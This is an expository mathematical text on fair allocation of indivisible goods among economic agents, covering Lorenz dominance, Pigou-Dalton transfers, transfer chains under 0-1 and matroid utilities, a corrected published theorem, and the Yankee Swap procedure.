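Agent 1 would like $c$, but agent 3 would be worse off with $a$ in exchange. Agent 2 would accept $a$ for $b$, but agent 1 would gain nothing from that swap. No two-agent deal is Pareto-improving. But if agent 1 gives $a$ to agent 2, agent 2 gives $b$ to agent 3, and agent 3 gives $c$ to agent 1, then agent 1 gains and the others lose nothing. The example extends to a ring of any length.

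If the small values were 0 instead of 1, agent 1 could give $a$ to agent 2, which would maximize total utility. Here $a$ is worth a little to agent 1, so it wants something in return, which it can get only through a ring. A short list of possible improvements is still useful, because the agents (or a computer) can search for rings efficiently. Jin and Tao give a fast method that checks whether an allocation is Pareto-optimal and, if it is not, finds a Pareto-optimal one that leaves nobody worse off.

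With fractional ratios this no longer works, and checking Pareto optimality becomes coNP-complete. Even two agents may then need complicated trades. Suppose one agent has a ratio of 1.42 and holds goods that are small for both, while the other has a ratio of 1.41 and holds goods that are large for both. The smallest exchange that both would accept is 17 small goods for 12 large ones.

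## Why gradual equalising fails when goods cannot be split

Two-agent deals can make a group efficient under the right preferences, but they often can't make it equal when goods are indivisible. If agents could transfer utility in any amount, a richer agent could close the gap with a poorer one by giving some away. Deals among more agents solve only part of this problem.

### Pouring utility from rich to poor

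The result for pourable utility is a theorem of the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya. Magdalou (2021), in *A model of social welfare improving transfers*, traces a first version to a paper of 1929 and the complete one to their book of 1934, where the reader has to assemble it from four separate results. Take two utility vectors $x$ and $y$ with the same total. The following conditions are equivalent:

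- A finite sequence of Pigou-Dalton transfers leads from $y$ to $x$.
- For every $k$, the $k$ worst-off agents together have at least as much in $x$ as in $y$.
- $\sum_i \varphi(x_i) \ge \sum_i \varphi(y_i)$ for every concave function $\varphi$, that is, every function for which a further unit of utility never counts for more than the one before.

The last condition helps explain why welfare economists took up the theorem around 1970. People may disagree about how much more a unit matters to the poor than to the rich. As long as they agree that it matters at least as much to the poor, they will all rank $x$ at least as high as $y$.

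When a Lorenz improvement also raises the total, transfers alone are not enough. Endriss and colleagues cite a lemma, from a 1988 book by the economist Hervé Moulin, that a sequence of Pigou-Dalton transfers and Pareto improvements can achieve any Lorenz improvement. In *An Induction Theorem for Rearrangements* (1976), Chong had already proved a slightly stronger version, in which all the transfers come first and a single Pareto improvement follows.

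Chong's proof gives a procedure. Suppose three agents have utilities (1, 3, 11) and the goal is to reach (4, 5, 8). This is a Lorenz improvement because the utility of the worst-off agent rises from 1 to 4, the sum for the two worst-off rises from 4 to 9, and the sum for all three rises from 15 to 17.

| Step | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 3, 11) | none |
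| Agent 3 gives 1 unit to agent 2 | (1, 4, 10) | 2 |
| Agent 3 gives 4 units to agent 1 | (5, 4, 6) | 1 and 2 |
| Agent 3 gains 2 units | (5, 4, 8) | all |

The lowest entry in the goal is 4. At the start, agent 2 is the closest below 4 and agent 3 the closest above it, so agent 3 gives to agent 2 until one of them has exactly 4. Agent 2 reaches 4 and is finished. The lowest entry left in the goal is now 5, and the other two agents have 1 and 10, one below 5 and one above, so agent 3 gives to agent 1 until one of them has exactly 5. Only agent 3 is then left, with 6, and raising it to 8 is a Pareto improvement. With $n$ agents the recipe needs at most $n-1$ transfers, because each transfer brings an agent to its goal value.

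The procedure never gets stuck, because the goal is always a Lorenz improvement for the unfinished agents unless they have already reached it. Let $t$ be the lowest entry in the goal. Agents still below $t$ have less than any agent has in the goal, so a sum over them can't exceed the corresponding sum in the goal. Once the sum is long enough to include both traders, setting the finished agent aside subtracts $t$ from both sides of an inequality that already held, so it still holds.

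The agents end up with (5, 4, 8) rather than (4, 5, 8), but the Lorenz standard ignores who has which utility. This matters more if the donor must also stay ahead of the recipient. Two agents at (1, 9) can then reach (2, 8) but not (8, 2). Thon and Wallace (2004), in *Dalton transfers, inequality and altruism*, characterise the income allocations that such transfers can reach.

### Whole numbers are not the problem

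It would be natural to blame the trouble with indivisible goods on the fact that utilities then come in lumps. But lumps of equal size do no harm. Muirhead showed in 1903 that transfers of exactly one unit are enough to get between two vectors of natural numbers with the same total, as *Quasi-Triangularization of Matrix Polynomials over Arbitrary Fields* (2021) mentions in a quite different context. Frank and Murota (2018), in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*, state the theorem for whole numbers in general, including negative ones. For example, five unit transfers lead from (1, 3, 11) to (4, 5, 6):

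$$(1,3,11) \to (2,3,10) \to (3,3,9) \to (4,3,8) \to (4,4,7) \to (4,5,6).$$

Each transfer moves one unit of utility between two agents whose utilities differ by at least 2. If they differed by 1, the transfer would only swap their utilities. Magdalou similarly points out that incomes come in whole cents, and people still apply the theorem to them.

To equalise gradually, the agents need an allocation that produces each utility vector along the way. *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2013) describes the space of feasible utility vectors as sparse. If some allocation gives three agents utilities of 3, 32 and 4, they cannot assume that another gives them 13 each.

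### The missing stepping stone

Endriss and colleagues show that Moulin's lemma fails for indivisible goods. Their counterexample has three agents and two goods, and every agent values the empty bundle at 0.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ only | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_2$ only | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| both | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Agent 3 starts with both goods, so the utilities are (0, 0, 10). Any two-agent deal must be a gift from agent 3, because the others have nothing to trade. Here are the possible gifts to agent 1, and a coalitional deal in which agents 1 and 2 each get the good they like. Gifts to agent 2 are symmetric.

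| Deal | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Sums for the worst-off one, two, three |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 10) | 0, 0, 10 |
| $r_1$ to agent 1 | (6, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 7 |
| $r_2$ to agent 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 2 |
| Both to agent 1 | (7, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 7 |
| $r_1$ to agent 1 and $r_2$ to agent 2 | (6, 6, 0) | 0, 6, 12 |

The coalitional deal is a Lorenz improvement, but no two-agent deal is, because each one lowers the total from 10 to 7 or less. In Moulin's setting, the agents could go from (0, 0, 10) to (0, 4, 6) by a Pigou-Dalton transfer and from there to (0, 6, 6) by a Pareto improvement. In this example, no other allocation has a total of 10, so the agents cannot make any Pigou-Dalton transfer, including the one to (0, 4, 6).

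Two successive gifts would lead to the same final allocation. First, agent 3 gives $r_1$ to agent 1. This deal is equitable, because the lower utility of the two rises from 0 to 1, but it is not a Lorenz improvement, because the ordered vector becomes (0, 1, 6) and the total falls to 7. Agent 3 then gives $r_2$ to agent 2, which raises the total to 12. This deal is a Lorenz improvement, because the pair's ordered utilities go from (0, 1) to (0, 6), but it is not equitable, because the lower utility stays at 0. Neither rule allows both gifts, so a group that accepts only one kind of deal cannot reach the final allocation this way.

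Stopping halfway is the worse of the two outcomes in one respect, because the total is 3 lower than at the start and the lowest utility is still 0, as it must be when three agents share two goods.

Side payments do not make two-agent deals work here either. Agent 1 would pay at most 6 for $r_1$, and agent 3 would lose 9 in value by selling only that good. But if agents 1 and 2 buy at the same moment for 5.5 each, agent 3 receives 11 for goods worth 10 to it, and everyone gains. Without money, a deal that takes agent 3 from 10 to 0 counts as an improvement under the Lorenz standard. That judgement depends entirely on the principle that it doesn't matter which agent is worst off, and agent 3 could reasonably object.

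The example relies on synergy, since agent 3 values the goods at 10 together and at 1 each apart. Synergy isn't essential, though. Suppose three agents hold coins, and each coin is worth its face value to everybody:

| | Coins at the start | Value | Coins after a three-agent deal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 5 | 5, 1 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 2, 4 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 3, 4 | 7 | 3, 3 | 6 |

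Moving one unit of utility from agent 3 to agent 1 would turn (5, 6, 7) into (6, 6, 6), and this time the result is feasible. But agents 1 and 3 cannot reach it through a deal between the two of them, because they hold coins of 3, 4 and 5, and no selection of these adds up to 6. The other two pairs have odd totals and are already as equal as they can be. Agent 2 therefore has to exchange coins with the others, even though its own utility is the same before and after.

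They could also reach (6, 6, 6) through two-agent deals if agent 2 first gave its smallest coin to agent 1 and then swapped its 3 for agent 3's 4. But the gift only swaps the totals of agents 1 and 2, giving (6, 5, 7), so a rule that requires strict improvement forbids it.

### What is left of the theorem

The path in Moulin's lemma can guide agents or serve only as an argument for the Lorenz standard. Agents can follow it only if each vector on it corresponds to an actual allocation. The argument for the Lorenz standard still works if the path includes vectors that no allocation produces.

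*An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (2012) uses Chong's theorem to argue for Lorenz dominance. Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive ranking that counts both Pareto improvements and Pigou-Dalton transfers as improvements, so every other such ranking includes all its comparisons. Someone who accepts both kinds of step, even between vectors that no allocation produces, therefore has to prefer (0, 6, 6) to (0, 0, 10). To reject that preference, agent 3 would have to object to one of the steps.

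The theorem is still useful in proofs about indivisible items. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) starts from the utility vector of a Lorenz-dominating allocation and constructs every other feasible vector from it, using only transfers that increase inequality and outright losses of utility. Neither operation can raise any welfare measure the paper considers, so the Lorenz-dominating allocation maximises all of them. The intermediate vectors need not be feasible, because nobody has to carry out the operations.

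### Deals that overshoot

Some two-agent deals would improve the allocation but change too much to qualify as Pigou-Dalton transfers. In an example by Endriss and Maudet, Bob has an empty glass and Mary has a bottle of wine.

| Bundle | Bob | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| glass only | 3 | 5 |
| wine only | 12 | 7 |
| both | 15 | 17 |

Bob's utility is 3 and Mary's is 7, a gap of 4. If they swap, Bob has 12 and Mary has 5, a gap of 7. If one of them takes everything, the gap is 15 or 17. Inequality is therefore already as small as it can be. The Atkinson index is also slightly lower before the swap (0.083) than after it (0.089).

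Yet the swap raises the lower utility from 3 to 5 and the total from 10 to 17, so it is both an equitable deal and a Lorenz improvement. It isn't a Pareto improvement, because Mary loses 2. Bob and Mary have no Pareto improvement or Pigou-Dalton transfer available, so agents who accept only these deals would keep the goods they have. If Mary could give Bob 2 units of utility directly, they would both have 5. But the swap lowers her utility by 2 and raises his by 9, leaving her with 5 and him with 12.

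Simple algebra shows how the standards for a pair of agents differ. Suppose the richer agent has $g$ more utility than the poorer agent, and a deal lowers the richer agent's utility by $c$ and raises the poorer agent's by $b$, where $b$ and $c$ are positive.

| The deal is | if |
|---|---|
| a Pigou-Dalton transfer | $b = c$ and $c < g$ |
| a Pigou-Dalton transfer in a relaxed sense | $b \ge c$ and $b + c < 2g$ |
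| an equitable deal | $c < g$ |
| a Lorenz improvement | $b \ge c$ and $c \le g$, but not $b = c = g$ |

Endriss uses the relaxed sense, which allows the pair's total to rise as long as the gap shrinks. He considers it more suitable for settings where agents cannot transfer utility directly. It would admit many deals that the strict definition excludes for no good reason, but not Bob and Mary's swap, which has $g = 4$, $c = 2$ and $b = 9$ and so widens the gap. The gift of $r_1$ to agent 1 in the earlier example, with $g = 10$, $c = 9$ and $b = 6$, narrows the gap but fails because the richer agent loses more than the poorer one gains.

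With pourable utility, $b$ always equals $c$, and the donor can choose an amount smaller than $g$. With indivisible goods, either condition can fail. When the agents agree on each good's value, as with the coins, $b$ still equals $c$, but a good may be worth $g$ or more. If one agent has a single coin of 10 and the other has nothing, handing over the coin only reverses their positions.

Overshooting like Bob and Mary's is the easiest problem to fix, because it comes from too narrow a rule. If they accept any deal that is a Lorenz improvement, they can make the swap, which changes their ordered utilities from (3, 7) to (5, 12). In a group of two, every deal is a two-agent deal, so this rule always leads to a Lorenz-optimal allocation. It doesn't help the three agents at (0, 0, 10), because no deal between two of them is a Lorenz improvement.

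### When Lorenz curves cross

There may also be no single best allocation to aim for. The Lorenz curve of an allocation plots the combined utility of the $k$ worst-off agents against $k$. If the curves of two allocations cross, neither dominates the other.

Pourable utility with a fixed maximum total leaves no room for doubt. The $k$ worst-off of $n$ agents never have more than $k/n$ of the total, so an equal split of the highest total dominates everything else. With indivisible goods this split may not exist, and the next best candidates may be incomparable. Additive utilities for two agents and three goods are enough to show this:

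| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Agent 1 has no use for $c$, so agent 2 should keep it. That leaves four ways to assign $a$ and $b$:

| Agent 1 holds | Utilities of agents 1, 2 | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 9) | 0 | 9 |
| $a$ | (1, 7) | 1 | 8 |
| $b$ | (2, 5) | 2 | 7 |
| $a$ and $b$ | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |

Each unit the worse-off agent gains lowers the group's total utility by one unit. All four allocations are Lorenz-optimal and none is Lorenz-dominating, so agents who accept only Lorenz improvements will stay at whichever allocation they start from. Equitable deals lead to (3, 3), while deals with side payments leave agent 2 with all the goods, and any sharing happens through money. A coalitional deal cannot help, because the agents already have every possible deal available. They need to decide how much total utility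 they would give up for the worse-off agent, which the Lorenz standard does not determine.

The number of incomparable allocations can grow exponentially with the number of goods. Suppose agent 1 values $m$ goods at 1, 2, 4 and so on, and agent 2 values each of them at twice as much. Add one more good that is worthless to agent 1 and worth $2^m - 1$ to agent 2. Agent 1 can then have any whole-number utility from 0 to $2^m - 1$, and each unit it gains lowers agent 2's utility by two, so there are $2^m$ Lorenz-optimal allocations. Eleven goods are enough to produce 1,024 of them. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) constructs a planning problem with the same trade-off, in which every deterministic policy has a different Lorenz-optimal vector.

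Lorenz curves can also cross when the totals are equal, although this takes at least three agents. Endriss asks which of the vectors (1, 2, 8, 9) and (1, 3, 5, 11) is more equal. Both add up to 20. The two worst-off agents have more in the second (4 rather than 3), but the three worst-off have more in the first (11 rather than 9). An inequality index can settle such cases, but different indices can rank the vectors differently. The Gini index measures the area between the Lorenz curve and the straight line of perfect equality, as a share of the area under that line. It is 0.30 for the first vector and 0.32 for the second, so the first is more equal by this measure. The Robin Hood index is based on how much utility would have to move from agents above the average to agents below it. This is 7 units for the first vector and 6 for the second, so the second is more equal by this measure.

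Frank and Murota's example of crossing curves has two vectors, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 1), again with equal totals. The first has the higher minimum and the second has the lower maximum, so the egalitarian aims of raising the minimum and lowering the maximum conflict. Frank and Murota prove that this cannot happen if the set contains a vector that Lorenz dominates all the others with the same total, because such a vector is best by both criteria, even when the comparison continues through the whole list of utilities.

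Some constrained problems do have a Lorenz-dominant solution, even when perfect equality is impossible. *Teacher transfers* (2025) studies how to even out staffing deficits by moving teachers between schools, and proves that a known algorithm produces a Lorenz-dominant transfer. The result builds on *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (Dutta and Ray, 1989), which studies people who believe in equality but act selfishly. It looks for the most equal way to divide a group's earnings without giving any subgroup a reason to leave. In convex games, where a newcomer adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one, one division that meets this condition Lorenz dominates all the others that do.

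Frank and Murota study the integral points of base-polyhedra. These sets of whole-number vectors have no harmful gaps and always contain a Lorenz-dominating member. Their two-vector example is the intersection of two such sets, so the guarantee can fail when agents must satisfy two systems of constraints at once, even if it holds for each system alone.

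## Goods that are either needed or not: single transfers and chains

If all agents have 0-1 utilities, a sequence of one-item transfers that are either Pareto-improving or Pigou-Dalton transfers does not always end at a Lorenz-optimal allocation. Theorem 9 of the 2006 article by Endriss and colleagues states that it does, and is therefore false. The mistake is understandable. An agent's utility is the number of needed goods it holds, so giving another agent a good that both need transfers exactly one unit of utility. This seems to remove the obstacles to gradual equalising. The theorem can be repaired by allowing a slightly larger class of deals.

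### Three agents who get stuck

Three agents and three goods are enough for a counterexample:

| | Needs | Holds | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $a$ | nothing | 0 |
| Agent 2 | $a$, $b$ | $a$ | 1 |
| Agent 3 | $b$, $c$ | $b$, $c$ | 2 |

The agents can make six one-item transfers:

| Transfer | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ to agent 1 | (1, 0, 2) | agents 1 and 2 trade places |
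| $a$ to agent 3 | (0, 0, 2) | one unit lost |
| $b$ to agent 1 | (0, 1, 1) | one unit lost |
| $b$ to agent 2 | (0, 2, 1) | agents 2 and 3 trade places |
| $c$ to agent 1 | (0, 1, 1) | one unit lost |
| $c$ to agent 2 | (0, 1, 1) | one unit lost |

None of these is a Pareto improvement, and none shrinks the utility gap between giver and receiver while keeping their total utility the same. The agents therefore stop at (0, 1, 2). But if agent 1 had $a$, agent 2 had $b$ and agent 3 had $c$, the utilities would be (1, 1, 1), which is a Lorenz improvement.

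Moving more goods between two agents doesn't help. Agents 1 and 2 have only one good between them. Agents 1 and 3 hold nothing that agent 1 needs. Agents 2 and 3 have three goods, so after any deal between them, one would still have at most one unit.

The error comes late in the proof. Endriss and colleagues suppose that the agents have stopped at $A$ although some allocation $A'$ Lorenz dominates it. If $A'$ has a higher total, they correctly conclude that some agent holds a good that only others need and can still give it away. If the totals are equal, they find the first position $k$ at which the ordered vector of $A'$ has the higher entry, and call the $k$ worst-off agents in $A$ poor and the others rich. They correctly infer that some needed good must go from a rich agent to a poor one, because the poor agents together have more in $A'$.

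They then conclude that moving this good by itself would be a Pigou-Dalton transfer, but such a transfer requires the rich agent to be at least two units ahead of the poor one. In the example, agent 1 is poor and the good is $a$, whose "rich" owner, agent 2, is only one unit ahead. A rich agent may even have the same utility as a poor one. If the utilities are (1, 1, 4) and could be (2, 2, 2), then $k=1$, so only one of the two agents with utility 1 counts as poor and the other counts as rich.

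### What single transfers do achieve

The deals in Theorem 9 still lead to the highest total utility, since the agents can give away every good they don't need. They also lead to an allocation that is envy-free up to one good, meaning that if one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Suppose agent $i$ would still envy agent $j$ whichever good we removed. Then $j$'s bundle contains at least two more of the goods $i$ needs than $i$'s own bundle does. Once the agents have stopped making useful gifts, $j$ needs those goods too, so $j$ is at least two units ahead and can make a Pigou-Dalton transfer to $i$.

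*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020) uses the same idea in an algorithm for a wider class of preferences. The algorithm starts from an allocation with the highest total utility and moves one good at a time from an envied agent to an envious one.

The allocation with utilities (0, 1, 2) passes this fairness test, because agent 1 envies agent 2 only because of $a$ and has no use for agent 3's goods. The inequality can also be much larger. Suppose five agents have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each needs its own goods and those of the agent one step above. Transferring a good to another agent who needs it then only swaps the utilities of two neighbours, so no single transfer reduces the inequality, although (1, 2, 2, 2, 3) is feasible.

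### Transfer chains

In the three-agent example, agent 3 can give $b$ to agent 2 while agent 2 gives $a$ to agent 1. Agent 2 loses one needed good and receives another, so only the utilities of agents 1 and 3 change. This is a transfer chain, and a chain with one link is an ordinary one-item transfer. *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) calls a chain narrowing if the agent that loses a unit starts at least two units ahead of the agent that gains one.

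Allowing narrowing chains corrects Theorem 9. With 0-1 utilities, any sequence of Pareto-improving one-item transfers and narrowing chains ends at a Lorenz-dominating allocation, which is a stronger result than the Lorenz-optimal allocation stated in the original theorem.

It is easiest to let the agents remove waste first. A good is wasted if its holder doesn't need it but someone else does. Once gifts have removed all the waste, the total is as high as possible and only narrowing chains are left. Suppose a chain takes a unit from an agent with utility $x$ and adds one to an agent with utility $y$, where $x \ge y+2$. The sum of all the squared utilities changes by

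$$(x-1)^2 + (y+1)^2 - x^2 - y^2 = 2(y - x + 1) \le -2.$$

The sum of squares is a whole number that cannot fall below zero, so the agents must eventually run out of narrowing chains. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* uses the same argument to show that its transfers end. The agents can mix gifts and chains in any order, because gifts raise the total and chains never lower it.

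We can use the shortfall test to show that the final allocation $A$ is Lorenz-dominating. That means showing that, for every other allocation $B$ and every threshold $t$, the total shortfall below $t$ is no larger in $A$ than in $B$. Utilities are whole numbers, so we only need to check whole-number thresholds.

1. Let $D$ contain every agent with less than $t$ in $A$, and every agent from whom a chain leads to one of them. No chain is narrowing, so the giver is at most one unit ahead of the receiver. Everyone in $D$ therefore has at most $t$.
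2. Nobody outside $D$ holds a good that a member of $D$ needs, because a chain could start with that good and its holder would belong to $D$. The members of $D$ therefore hold every good that any of them needs. No good is wasted, so they could not have a higher combined utility in $B$.
3. Everyone outside $D$ has at least $t$ in $A$, so the whole shortfall in $A$ belongs to $D$. It equals $t$ times the size of $D$, minus the combined utility of $D$. In $B$, the combined utility of $D$ is no higher, so the shortfall is at least as large.

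The argument doesn't assume that a Lorenz-dominating allocation exists, so it also proves that one does.

Zhu and colleagues instead compare a stuck allocation with a leximin-maximal one and draw an arrow for each good that has a different holder in the two. The arrows form rings and chains. Rings do not change any utilities, so if the stuck allocation were worse under leximin, at least one chain would have to be narrowing.

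### Two utilities change, but many bundles do

In terms of utilities, a narrowing chain is the same as a Pigou-Dalton transfer. One agent loses a unit, a poorer agent gains it, and everyone else's utility stays the same. The theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and its whole-number version are about utilities, so they apply to both in the same way. But the agents in the middle of the chain have to hand over one good and accept another, so a chain among three or more agents is a coalitional deal.

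The definition of a Pigou-Dalton transfer in Endriss and colleagues' 2003 paper requires the deal to involve only two agents and to leave every other agent's utility unchanged. The second condition is redundant, since the other agents keep their bundles. If we dropped the two-agent limit but kept the second condition, the definition would also include narrowing chains.

A chain may have to include every agent. Suppose there are $n$ agents and $n$ goods. Agent 1 needs good 1, and every other agent $i$ needs goods $i-1$ and $i$. At the start, agent 1 has nothing, agent $n$ has goods $n-1$ and $n$, and each agent $i$ in between has good $i-1$. The utilities are (0, 1, …, 1, 2). With $n$ goods the total cannot exceed $n$, and the only whole-number vector within that limit that leximin ranks higher is (1, 1, …, 1). Only one allocation produces it, because agent 1 must have good 1, so agent 2 must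 have good 2, and so on. Moving to that allocation from the initial one changes every agent's bundle.

Every equitable deal and every Lorenz improvement is a leximin improvement, so under either rule the agents have exactly one acceptable deal, and it involves all $n$ of them. Under the Pareto-improving rule they have none, because agent $n$ would lose a unit. The general necessity theorem relied on agents who become discontented when they receive an extra good, but here large deals are necessary even with very simple preferences.

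The long flat stretch in the middle of this example is typical. Suppose the shortest available narrowing chain has more than one link and ends with an agent at utility $y$. If an agent in the middle had utility $y+2$ or more, a shorter chain could start there. If an agent in the middle were two or more units below the first agent, a shorter chain could end there. So every agent in the middle must have exactly $y+1$, and the first agent must have $y+2$. Therefore, whenever single transfers are not enough, the obstacle is a row of agents with equal utility between one agent with a unit more and one with a unit less.

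### Transfers that only trade places

This also suggests that agents could avoid large deals if they may make one-item transfers that only swap two agents' utilities. In the three-agent example, agent 2 gives $a$ to agent 1, which changes the utilities to (1, 0, 2). Agent 3 is now two units ahead of agent 2, so giving $b$ to agent 2 is an ordinary Pigou-Dalton transfer and results in (1, 1, 1). The same method works for any shortest narrowing chain. Starting at the poor end, each swap moves the low utility one agent along the chain, until it reaches the agent next to the richest.

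One-item transfers are then always enough to reach a Lorenz-dominating allocation, but not every sequence of them leads to one any longer. If two agents need the only copy of a good, they can pass it back and forth forever. Agents who chose among the permitted transfers at random would reach an optimum with probability 1, because some sequence of permitted transfers always leads to one and no permitted transfer makes the ordered vector worse. This might take a long time, and the agents would have no reason to stop transferring goods once they reached an optimum.

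Splitting up the chain also creates a risk for the agents in the middle. Agent 2 has to give away its only useful good before it receives a replacement, and agent 3 might change its mind. A single deal avoids this risk because agent 2 is never left without a useful good.

### The furniture example

Endriss and colleagues had already tried to show in 2003 that 0-1 utilities can make large deals necessary. In their example, three people are furnishing their flats:

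| | Needs | Holds | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | picture | desk | 0 |
| Bob | desk, chair | chair | 1 |
| Carlos | picture, chair, cushion | picture, cushion | 2 |

They propose that Carlos give Ann the picture, Ann give Bob the desk and Bob give Carlos the chair, all at once. This changes the ordered utilities from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2). They say that only a very complex equitable deal among all three would reach this better allocation.

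But Carlos can give Ann the picture. The lower utility of the two rises from 0 to 1, so the gift is equitable, and everyone then has a utility of 1. Four goods cannot give three people two units each, so egalitarian welfare is already as high as possible. If Ann then gives Bob the desk, which she doesn't need, the ordered utilities are (1, 1, 2), just as in the proposed deal. This second gift is Pareto-improving but not equitable, because Ann's utility stays at 1. The example therefore shows that two-agent equitable deals can miss a leximin-maximal allocation, but it doesn't show that they can miss the highest egalitarian welfare.

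The counterexample to Theorem 9 proves what Endriss and colleagues wanted to show, because egalitarian welfare can rise from 0 to 1 only through a deal among all three agents. The longer line extends this result to any number of agents.

A few pages before Theorem 9, the 2006 article refers back to the furniture example to support this point, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. With 0-1 utilities, every Lorenz-optimal allocation is Lorenz-dominating and so has the highest egalitarian welfare. If Theorem 9 were true, single transfers could always reach that level.

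### When goods can be redundant

Chains become even more important when a good can be useful alone but redundant alongside others. For example, students who want as many courses as possible may be unable to take two at the same hour. Matroid-rank utilities cover such cases, since each further good adds 0 or 1 and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one it contains. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* describes art students who want to work as many shifts as they can as museum guides but cannot work certain combinations.

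With these utilities, the agents may need a chain just to remove waste. Suppose agent 1 can use either $a$ or $b$ but gains nothing more from having both. Agent 2 can use only $a$, and agent 3 can use neither. Agent 1 holds $a$ and agent 3 holds $b$. If agent 3 gives $b$ to agent 1 and agent 1 gives $a$ to agent 2, then agent 2 gains and nobody loses. No two-agent deal is Pareto-improving, because agent 1 would lose by giving up $a$ without receiving $b$, and would gain nothing by receiving $b$ while keeping $a$.

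*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* proves that such chains are always available. If the total utility could be higher, some chain raises one agent's utility without lowering anyone else's, so every Pareto-optimal allocation has the highest total. If the total is at its maximum but the allocation is not leximin-maximal, the agents can find a narrowing chain.

The same paper shows that many welfare measures then agree on the best allocations. Among allocations with the highest total, the leximin-maximal ones also minimise the sum of squares and any other symmetric and strictly convex function of the utilities. Zhu and colleagues point out that the measures can rank other allocations differently. One of their measures counts the pairs of goods each agent holds and adds up these counts, with a lower total being better. The total is 46 for (0, 5, 9) and 47 for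 (2, 2, 10), so the first ranks higher. The second ranks higher if we instead minimise the sum of all the gaps between agents, which is 18 for the first and 16 for the second.

### Why a Lorenz-dominating allocation exists

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige derive the existence of a Lorenz-dominating allocation from how much each group could have if it took all the goods. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, they define this amount for a group $S$ as

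$$W(S) = \max_A \sum_{i \in S} u_i(A).$$

An agent adds no more to $W$ by joining a larger group than by joining a smaller one, because more members compete for the same goods. Dutta and Ray's theorem on egalitarian division then applies.

That theorem isn't enough on its own here, because it allows utilities to take any value. If two agents need the same single good, its solution gives them half a unit each, which is impossible if the good is indivisible. Ortega (2017), in *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences*, applies the theorem to a setting where agents either need an object or don't. Fractions make sense there because a lottery can give each agent a chance of receiving the object. Ortega proves that the egalitarian solution Lorenz dominates every other efficient solution and gives each agent a uniquely determined expected utility.

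For whole goods, the missing step comes from discrete mathematics. A standard theorem about matroids shows that a whole-number vector comes from some allocation if it gives no group $S$ more than $W(S)$ and has the highest total possible under that limit. These vectors form one of the gap-free sets described earlier, which always have a Lorenz-dominating member. Frank and Murota (2020) call such sets M-convex in *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets*.

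Frank and Murota also study a step that moves one unit from one entry of the vector to another that is at least 2 smaller, provided the new vector is still in the set. They prove that a vector is leximin-maximal exactly when no such step is possible. The step changes only two entries, but carrying it out with actual goods may require a long chain of transfers between agents.

They also give a way to verify an optimum without searching for chains. It is enough to divide the agents into tiers, from the best-off downwards, so that utilities within a tier differ by at most 1 and the agents in the top tiers together have as little utility as they can have in any allocation with the highest total utility.

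Borradaile and colleagues had proved a version of this result for graphs, as Frank and Murota recount. Their problem is to give each edge of a graph a direction so that the points' numbers of incoming edges are as even as possible. Each edge represents a good that only its two endpoints need, and its direction determines which of them gets it. Reversing a path of edges is a transfer chain. They proved that a set of directions is optimal exactly when no path reversal would move a unit between two points whose numbers of incoming edges differ by at least 2. This is the repaired Theorem 9 for the case in which exactly two agents need each good.

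The sum of squares is useful for more than proving that the process stops. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (2018) shows that in an M-convex set, the vectors with the smallest sum of squares are exactly those that make the largest entries as small as possible. This equivalence can fail when a vector must belong to two M-convex sets at once. In the paper's example, (3, 3, 3, 0) has a smaller largest entry than (2, 2, 4, 1), 3 rather than 4, but a larger sum of squares, 27 rather than 25.

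The existence result is also sensitive to small differences in value. Suppose two agents share two goods, and each good is worth $1+\varepsilon$ to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, where $\varepsilon > 0$. Giving both goods to agent 1 maximises the total value, but giving each agent one good leaves the worse-off agent with more. Neither allocation Lorenz dominates the other, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

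### Yankee Swap

Viswanathan and Zick build a Lorenz-dominating allocation from scratch instead of repairing an existing one. They had course registration in mind and wanted a procedure that students could understand. The procedure, Yankee Swap, is named after a party game in which guests may take presents from one another.

All goods start in a pile, and a fixed priority order breaks ties between agents. The procedure repeats the following steps.

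1. Choose the agent with the lowest utility among those still playing.
2. Look for a chain that starts at the pile and ends with this agent. The agent may take a useful good from the pile, or take one from somebody who can replace it, either from the pile or from another agent who can replace theirs, and so on.
3. If there is such a chain, carry it out. The chosen agent gains one unit and nobody else loses anything.
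4. If there is none, the agent stops playing. It can still take part in other agents' chains, but its utility no longer changes.

The procedure ends when nobody is left playing. (The printed pseudocode chooses the poorest of all agents, including those who have stopped, and so might never finish. The accompanying text has the correct rule.)

With the three agents from the counterexample and priority in the order 3, 2, 1, the procedure might run as follows:

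| Round | Chosen agent | What happens | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | takes $b$ from the pile | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | takes $a$ from the pile | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | takes $a$ from agent 2, who takes $b$ from agent 3, who takes $c$ from the pile | (1, 1, 1) |

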